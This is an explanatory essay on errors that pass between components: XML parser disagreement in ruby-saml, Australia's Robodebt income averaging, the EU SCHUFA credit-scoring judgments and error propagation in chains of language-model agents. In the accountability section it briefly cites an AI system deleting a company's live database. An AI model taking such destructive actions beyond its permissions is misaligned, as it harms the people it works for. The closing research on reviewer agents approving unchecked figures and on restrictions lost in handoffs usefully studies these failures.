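These theorems have limited direct bearing on ruby-saml. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all pairs, but people can still prove that a particular pair agrees. It also concerns strings of unlimited length. If a service accepts only documents of up to 1,000 bytes, there are finitely many to test, and the obstacle is the amount of work, since there are about 10 to the power of 2,408 of them.

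More importantly, equivalence in these theorems means accepting the same strings. REXML and Nokogiri could accept the same document and still build different trees from it. Similarly, two arithmetic grammars might both accept "8 − 3 − 2", but one might group it as (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, and the other as 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7. Even a perfect test of whether the grammars accept the same expressions would not detect this difference.

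Developers search for disagreements by *differential testing*, in which they give several parsers the same input and compare the results. Such tests can reveal a disagreement but cannot show that none exists. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies the method to pickle, a Python format for saving data, and describes earlier work that found disagreements among parsers of web addresses. Stöckli found his attack on ruby-saml with help from a related tool that generates test inputs automatically.

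A proof that both parsers meet the same complete specification would provide that assurance. *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for a compact data encoding that mobile networks use. Its tests found 20 types of departure from the standard in other implementations. Some of those implementations never checked whether a number was in the permitted range.

Sassaman and colleagues are right that disagreement between parsers is a common source of insecurity, but their requirement is stricter than ruby-saml needed. Taking the digest from the verified block would have made the parsers' disagreement harmless. That fix works only where one component can pass its verified structure to the next. If a firewall and the server behind it parse the same traffic separately, their readings still have to match.

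### How tolerant a program should be

Programmers had long followed advice that made such differences more likely. In 1981 Jon Postel, an editor of early internet standards, wrote that programs should "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Eric Allman's *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011) explains that the aim was to let independently written network software work together as widely as possible.

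The advice made sense for a new network, because no specification is perfect and different teams will read the same one differently. If every program had rejected every irregularity, small mistakes would have cut off parts of the early internet. Postel also set a limit that later versions of the advice often left out. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) points out that, under an earlier standard, programs were to overlook technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". A 1989 standard gave the sensible example of a program written to handle four error codes, which should not crash when it receives a fifth.

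Tolerance can also limit damage. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes the system networks use to exchange information about available routes. The original standard required a network to reset its whole connection with a neighbour after one invalid update. Many networks dropped only the affected route instead, and a later standard adopted that practice with precise rules.

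But tolerating one program's mistakes pressures every later program to tolerate them too. Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty optional field. The standard allowed such messages, but clients had to avoid them to reach those servers. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that programs stop with a visible error when they receive faulty input, and that their developers then fix the software or the standard. They accept that this works only where people can update the software. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, recorded approval as "broad but not unanimous" because of concerns about how widely the guidance applied.

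Sassaman and colleagues propose replacing "be liberal" with "be definite about what you accept". They would have designers define valid messages with a simple grammar and generate the parser from it. They present this as a stricter reading of Postel, since a program can hardly tell whether a faulty message is clear unless its designers have settled which other messages it might be confused with.

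The critics have the better case for sign-in documents, because wrongly rejecting one makes a sign-in fail, while wrongly accepting one can give an attacker access to an account. Strictness would have only partly helped ruby-saml. When Nokogiri parsed malformed XML, it recorded the errors and continued, so a program had to check for them. GitHub found that rejecting documents with such errors would have blocked at least one of the attacks, but the parsers could still have read the same document differently.

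The SAML standard permits arbitrary content in some places and any number of assertions. GitHub therefore wrote a narrower definition of a valid document, which allowed exactly one assertion. Its engineers began with samples from Entra and Okta, two identity providers that accounted for nearly 85% of its single sign-on traffic. They then tested the definition against millions of real requests and added back only the structures that appeared in them. A smaller service that wanted to be as strict would have far less traffic from which to learn what its users' identity providers send.

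## A yearly income read as a fortnightly one: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Its software took a person's yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and raised a debt if the person appeared to have earned too much for the benefits they had received. The software had ordinary bugs, but the main error was in the design, because a yearly figure cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

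Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme as head of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and testimony. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface and overview of the commission's findings, in which Holmes calls Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### From a pay record to a tax refund

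Australian employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker in a financial year (July to June) and over what period. They did not have to give the exact period and could enter the whole year. The tax office passed these records to the Department of Human Services, the agency that paid benefits. People on benefits had already declared their earnings to the agency each fortnight, because the law based each payment on that fortnight's income.

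The agency's system matched the two sets of records to find discrepancies. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from a later test case, the 2017 version multiplied a person's yearly pay by the share of the year they had spent on benefits, then compared the result with what they had declared. By this method, someone on benefits for three months should have declared a quarter of their yearly pay.

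The agency then asked the person to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the agency divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the employment period. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and added up the differences. The sum became a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

The agency could then recover the debt through the tax office. When a former recipient lodged a tax return and was due a refund, the tax office's system alerted the agency's system, which checked for unpaid debts and automatically sent back a demand. The tax office then withheld the refund, up to the size of the debt. The tax office thus supplied the records at the start of the pipeline and, at the end, acted on a debt that the agency had calculated from them.

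Those records were usually correct as yearly totals, and the agency knew they covered a year, whereas the orbiter's navigators did not know their file was in the wrong unit. The tax office did not check what the agency did with the records. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a tax official told the inquiry that the office had taken no specific steps to satisfy itself that every use was lawful. When the office tried to learn more about the scheme, the agency was not open with it.

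### A debt for benefit correctly paid

Suppose someone earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully declaring zero earnings each time. The employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, and dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight.

This example uses a simplified benefit rule to show the effect. A person receives A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$100 in that fortnight.

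| Per fortnight | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,600 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

The debt is 16 × A$450, or A$7,200, and the penalty brings it to A$7,920, although the agency had paid the right amount. Averaging also understates the person's earnings while they were in work, by A$1,600 a fortnight, but this doesn't reduce the debt because they claimed nothing then. In effect, the calculation moves A$16,000 of wages from the fortnights when the person earned them to fortnights when they earned nothing.

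A check of the arithmetic would show no error, since the 26 averaged amounts add up to A$26,000. The 2017 discrepancy test would also have selected this person, because it would have compared expected declarations of A$16,000 (16/26 of A$26,000) with actual declarations of zero.

### When averaging gives the right answer

Averaging is sure to give the correct fortnightly income if the person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period the employer reported. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, set essentially this condition, saying that an averaged figure could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had a consistent fortnightly income over periods that precisely matched the employer's.

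The errors from averaging sometimes cancel out. Under the simple rule above, a person on benefits all year who earns A$400 and A$800 in alternate fortnights should receive A$350 and then A$150. Averaging gives A$600 of earnings and A$250 of benefit each fortnight, so the total is right even though the figure for each fortnight is wrong. But if the same person's earnings alternate between zero and A$2,600, the correct benefit is A$500 and then nothing. Averaging gives A$1,300 of earnings and no benefit each fortnight, which produces a false debt of A$500 for every two fortnights.

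Few people on benefits met the condition. A researcher who analysed government data for the Royal Commission reported in The Conversation that, among recipients with earnings, only a small share had a stable income over a financial year: under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for the main unemployment and student benefits, and 5–10% for parenting payments. Among those with variable incomes, more than 80% had periods when their pay differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Most unemployed people and students also received benefits for only part of the year, as in the worked example.

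No formula can recover 26 fortnightly amounts from their sum, but the yearly total was useful as a reason to investigate. If someone was on benefits all year and declared A$10,000 while their employer reported A$26,000, one of the records is probably wrong. If someone was on benefits for only part of the year, the gap may be wages earned in the other months, and the agency would have to ask the employer for the dates.

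### The checks that officers used to make

For years before Robodebt, the agency had compared tax records with recipients' declarations, but only to choose files for manual review. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, concentrating on those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. The agency could raise a debt only after this review.

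The agency removed these checks in stages. In the 2015 pilot and an early manual version, staff still handled the cases, but could raise a debt from the tax data alone if the recipient did not respond. An online system took over most of the work in 2016, with a limited release in July and a full one in September. The agency was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. The predicted savings depended on involving staff as little as possible.

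A version introduced in February 2017 brought officers back for cases where the recipient had not replied. They searched the agency's records for an explanation and tried twice to reach the person by phone. But they were told not to use the fortnightly earnings the person had originally declared unless they could verify them by talking to that person. If the calls failed, they were to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to establish a debt. An officer could therefore follow every step without obtaining any independent evidence of the person's pay. A similar problem arises in European law on credit scores when a person formally makes the decision but relies on a machine's figure.

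### How the burden of proof moved

Under the old practice, the agency had to find evidence of an overpayment. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the averaged figure or accept the debt. This could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former employer to learn they had been on benefits.

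Contacting the agency was also difficult. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Many former recipients had moved and never saw the letters. The 2015 pilots had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. A failure to respond was weak evidence of what someone had earned, because people who had moved could miss the letter whether or not they owed money.

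People who replied could also end up with a wrong debt. The agency asked them to confirm the employer's name and their total earnings, and many did because the total was correct. It did not warn them that it would average that total, often over a whole year in which they had worked for only a few months. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Their debt notices did not explain the calculation, so they could not easily find the error.

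### Deanna Amato's debt

Deanna Amato worked full time in the first half of the 2011–12 financial year, then became a full-time student and received a student benefit. She declared her earnings as required. In February 2018 a compliance officer entered her yearly pay of A$24,811 into the agency's averaging tool. The tool divided it by the 366 days of that year and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. The result was a debt of A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10.

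The agency had written to an address that Amato had left in 2014, and one of its letters came back in October 2017. The officer left two phone messages and raised the debt within an hour of the second. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January.

When Amato phoned to ask about the debt, an officer carried out a quality check, found that the calculation included a fortnight before her payments began, and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42. But the officer used the same averaged income, so the check could not detect the false assumption about her pay.

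Amato sued in June 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. In July the agency wrote to her former employer and her bank, and both replied within two weeks. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) notes that the agency had not used its powers to ask them before raising the debt. Their records showed that the agency had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 across two others.

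Before the case came to a hearing, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to The Canberra Times, the orders stated that the agency had "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato earned the same amount each fortnight. The earnings she had declared were evidence to the contrary. The agency's conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful.

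### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The government had received the same objection five years earlier. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached cabinet in March no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the agency would not change how it assessed income.

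The Royal Commission found that, if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Frontline staff also raised concerns. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that averaging was causing. News reports described people who first heard of a debt from debt collectors, and one reported a young man's suicide. The commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the agency raised debts against them.

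The best opportunity to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. The policy department at first gave him only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the agency had since changed its process to meet the lawyers' concerns. Although his office was independent of the departments, the Ombudsman relied on their account when he reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

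Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The agency obtained better evidence in those cases and kept averaging in others. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the policy department in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft. The agency did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General's advice.

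### The claim that nothing had changed

The government's main defence was that Robodebt continued a long-standing practice. This was partly true, though a practice's age does not make it lawful. The agency had matched tax data for years and had sometimes averaged incomes, but the Royal Commission found that it had averaged them in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average reflected their actual income. That agreement supplied the evidence that the yearly total lacked. Under Robodebt, the agency averaged incomes automatically when it had no such evidence.

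A better defence was that averaging was a last resort, for people who had not provided information when given the chance. An agency needs some way to act when people ignore its letters, and some recipients probably had been overpaid. But the agency already held recipients' declarations and had the power to question employers and banks, as it eventually did for Amato. Questioning them would have taken more staff time and reduced the savings. The commission doubted that every debt was large enough to cover the cost of recovering it.

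### Compensation and responsibility

Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the A$112 million settlement covered interest for some recipients and legal costs. The refunds were separate from this amount.

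The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and the recipients' lawyers appealed in September 2024. The new claims included misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the whole proposed settlement at A$548.5 million. Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, and the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. In 2015 the government had expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7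 billion over five years.

Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. The New Daily (2024) reported that the anti-corruption commission thought it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence. It later opened an investigation in April 2025, led by a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest.

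The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the agency, intentionally misled officials of the policy department in 2015, while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators did not refer either case to prosecutors. They judged the admissible evidence insufficient for a conviction, partly because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

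The investigators cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corruption. Morrison had been the minister for social services when cabinet approved the scheme, and the Royal Commission had referred him for allegedly allowing cabinet to be misled. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. Both corruption findings were about deceiving other officials, not the decision to average people's incomes.

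### Rules for automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in public services. Under this framework, people affected would have a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain the process in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The commission separately recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. Publishing Robodebt's rules could have exposed the division by 26 without anyone having to reconstruct it from individual debts.

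Reform has gone further in other areas. The anti-corruption investigators noted in March 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and on cooperating with the Ombudsman. For example, officials must now state whether a proposal needs a change in the law. A general framework for automated decisions was still being debated. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the corruption findings in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) but called for stronger regulation of automated decision-making in government.

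## A credit score read by a lender: the SCHUFA judgment

The Australian government ran most of the Robodebt pipeline, so people with a false debt knew whom to sue. In consumer lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another acts on it, and each can refer a rejected applicant to the other. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, faced this problem after a lender refused her a loan. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which rules on the meaning of EU law when national courts ask it to, and led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment.

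### A refusal involving two companies

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. Its score is the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has.

Suppose 880 out of 1,000 people with OQ's characteristics repaid their loans, which gives her a score of 88%. If the bank lends only to people who score at least 90%, it turns her down. In this pipeline, SCHUFA's software is the producer, the score is the message and the bank is the consumer.

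A score of 88% can be correct for OQ's group even if she would certainly have repaid. The bank will never find out whether she would have, because it refused her the loan. If SCHUFA holds wrong data about her, it may also have put her in the wrong group.

OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

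In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU. SCHUFA argued that it had given her enough information and had already erased the score, so the referral was pointless. The CJEU took the case anyway and gave its judgment on 7 December 2023.

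### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if the person never objects.

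Article 22 allows such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Even then, the person must be able to put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

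Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had worried lawyers for years. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the rule, a bank could employ someone to approve whatever its software recommended. OQ's case raised a further difficulty, because the software and the person approving its output might belong to different companies. The case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

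### How a score became a decision

The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" affecting the person. The court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically from personal data, so this condition was met.
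3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

The court therefore concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

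At the second step, the court asked whether a machine had produced the score, not whether a machine had refused the loan. A bank employee who approves the software's recommendation therefore does not make the score any less automated. The employee's work matters only at the third step, if it makes the outcome depend less on the score.

The first step is not very convincing on its own. A probability of 88% does not by itself lead to a refusal, since a bank with a cutoff of 85% would have lent OQ the money. The argument from the law's purpose is stronger. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another act on it. In practice, the person would also lose the right to an explanation, as the following comparison shows.

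| | Knows how the score was calculated | Must explain if only the refusal is a decision | Must explain under the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | yes | no | yes |
| Bank | generally not | if its refusal is fully automated | if its refusal is fully automated |

On the narrower reading, only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. It cannot work this out from the score itself, because many different combinations of data could produce the same 88%. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and chose the broader reading partly to close it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties now fall on the agency as well as the lender.

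The judgment allowed SCHUFA's scoring only if one of the three exceptions applied, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. That court had identified only one possible basis for an exception, a German law on credit scores. It seriously doubted that this law was adequate, because the law regulated the use of a score and not its calculation.

### How much reliance is enough

The judgment sets no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The CJEU also refers to a score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit, which sounds like a stricter test. It did not have to choose between the two tests because the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed strong reliance.

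A refusal rate can't show how much a lender relies on a score either. Two banks could each refuse 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores for different reasons. The first looks only at the score. At the second, staff assess income and debts before they see the score, and they refuse the same people because low scores and heavy debts tend to go together. The score doesn't affect the second bank's decisions, even though its refusal rate is the same as the first's. To measure reliance, an investigator would have to find out how often each bank would have decided differently if the same applicant had had a different score.

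The test also makes an agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If SCHUFA sent the same 88% score to both banks, the score would count as a decision at the first but perhaps not at the second. An agency can ask its customers how they use its scores, but it cannot easily check their answers, so it is probably safest to treat every score as a decision.

The court's reasoning could apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare the basis for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. A program that ranks job applicants might fall under Article 22 if recruiters rarely look beyond the top of its list.

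### What a company has to explain

Once a score counts as a decision, the person scored can demand meaningful information about its logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the CJEU decided what that information must include.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not adequately explain to her how her score was produced.

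The agency provided nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. The judges in Vienna noticed that the information she had received contradicted the outcome. The score she was sent showed very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who recommended that the agency disclose at least:

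- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

The CJEU instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she needs the information to contest the decision. The complexity of a calculation doesn't excuse an agency from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the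 result.

Suppose a score starts at 500, gains 10 points for each year at the current address and loses 80 for each unpaid bill. A customer with one year and one unpaid bill scores 430. If the agency tells her she would have scored 510 without the bill, she knows it is worth checking whether the bill is hers. She could work this out herself from a formula this short, but would struggle with one that had 200 interacting terms. Even with the agency's explanation, she wouldn't know whether 510 would have got her the contract, because that depends on the phone company's cutoff, which the agency may not know.

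CK's contradictory score suggests a broader problem with explanations. They come from the same source as the score, and the recipient usually has no independent evidence that they describe the real calculation. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one behind the refusal, but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her other people's scores so that she could check for herself.

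Regulators and courts do most of the checking, and they also deal with trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court should not refuse all information. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU found that rule incompatible with the GDPR.

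This arrangement is better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy, but it is slow. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU gave its judgment on 27 February 2025.

### Whether responsibility can disappear between two companies

OQ's case is a small example of a general problem with automated systems. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that AI systems can do serious harm, but the means of assigning responsibility and remedying the harm have not kept up. When something goes wrong, they write, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". They focus mainly on AI agents and give three causes: no single party controls every link in the chain, the systems act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for human decisions made one after another.

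The usual reply is that a machine's action always goes back to human choices, because people set the objective, chose the threshold and connected one system to another. Medsker and Virmani themselves make this point about an AI system that deletes a company's live database, since people designed its training, defined its permissions and authorised its use. They object to calling such systems "autonomous" because the word can lead people to end an inquiry before examining those choices.

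The reply is correct on the facts of the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA chose what to predict, which data to use and how to weight them. The bank chose to buy the score, and in the example above it also chose the 90% cutoff. Nothing suggests that the software did anything its owners had not intended. SCHUFA also had plenty of time to answer OQ's request and declined, so speed was not the cause.

But the reply doesn't settle who has to answer OQ. In the example, a lower cutoff would have got her the loan, and different weights might have too. Each company's choice contributed to the refusal, and each could truthfully point to the other's. The company that had the information had no legal duty to answer her. The vacuum argument's claim about gaps in the law therefore holds up well here, although this gap existed without any unpredictable AI. The CJEU closed much of it by interpreting an existing rule.

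A sensible division would make each company answer for what it controls. The agency would answer for the score, and the lender for the cutoff and for how heavily it relies on the score. The two judgments make the agency answerable, but the lender's responsibility is less secure under the GDPR. A bank whose staff genuinely review each application may fall outside Article 22 and so owe no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). For loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive addresses this with rules due to apply from 20 November 2026, which let a consumer ask the lender for an explanation and a human review if the credit assessment involved automated processing. A phone contract like CK's may not count as credit, in which case the directive would not cover it.

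### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for companies that supply or use certain AI systems. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The act exempts some systems that only carry out preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. A credit agency therefore can't avoid these duties by arguing, as SCHUFA did, that the lender makes the decision. But the act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, whereas Article 22 applies to any automated processing.

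High-risk systems must automatically record events while they run, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Such a log could help an investigator find the score an agency's system produced for OQ, but it would not necessarily show what the bank did with that score.

The act also gives people two rights against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must tell them when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. They can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it was based on the system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This second right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

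These rights are easy to apply when a bank runs its own scoring system. If an agency runs the system and sells the bank a score, it is less clear whether the bank is a deployer or whether the agency has made a decision. The SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the agency has, but the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR. A strict reading of the AI Act could reopen the gap that the court closed.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes credit scoring. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus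 on AI Regulation*. The new date covers the logging duties and the duty to inform people. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the act, so it is debatable whether the delay applies to it.

A second part of the package, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Business groups welcomed it as a clarification.

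EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the Council's first draft appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a text, Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU has interpreted it.

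## An error passed along a chain of language-model agents

A credit score reaches the bank as the same number that left the agency. When language models work in sequence, each one usually rewrites what it receives, so an error can change form on the way and become harder to recognise. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this in a chain of four agents that produces financial reports:

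1. A researcher agent extracts exact figures from a company's filings with the US securities regulator.
2. An analyst agent calculates yearly changes and ratios from the researcher's text.
3. A writer agent turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words.
4. A reviewer agent checks whether the narrative is consistent with itself.

Each agent receives only the text its predecessor produced. The analyst, writer and reviewer never receive the filings, so they have no independent evidence about the company.

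### From a wrong figure to an approved report

In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent gives it as $71.2 billion.

| Agent | What it passes on | What someone would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | costs were $71.2 billion | one line of the filing |
| Analyst | costs rose 8.3% in a year | the figures for both years |
| Writer | "significant cost headwinds", with costs up 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions | both figures, and evidence about the cause |
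| Reviewer | approval as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" | all of the above |

An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure would be about 4% below that, so by the example's own numbers, the writer agent has explained an increase that did not happen.

The reviewer's verdict is accurate about the report's consistency, but the reviewer had no means of checking the $71.2 billion figure. A person who learns that the report passed a review may still take this as confirmation of the figure.

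A summary alone can give a weak claim the same kind of authority. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, built 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. In each set, several pages repeated a claim from a single unreliable source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 sets. But when it wrote a prose summary of each set and answered a question from the summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76. Newer models may be less prone to this. When answering from the pages themselves, GPT-4o presented 72 of the 100 claims as established, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none.

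Handoffs can also weaken a message. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how handoffs affect a fixed restriction on the next agent's work. When the handoff put a plan or deadline ahead of the restriction, a model acting as auditor found a loss in 28.3% of 120 cases. It found no loss when the restriction went straight to the next agent.

### A model with four states

Singh and Pawar describe the error's progress as a Markov process, in which the chance of each step depends only on the error's current state. The states, in order, are *raw fact*, *derived*, *narrative* and *invisible*. The chance that an error gets past a check is 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

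To measure the transition probabilities, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions. A program changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points, so the Boeing error, at 12.8%, is slightly smaller than the dollar errors they tested. At each handoff, another program compared the numbers in the text with reference values, allowing a 2% difference. It caught 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. Each transition probability is 100% minus the rate for that handoff.

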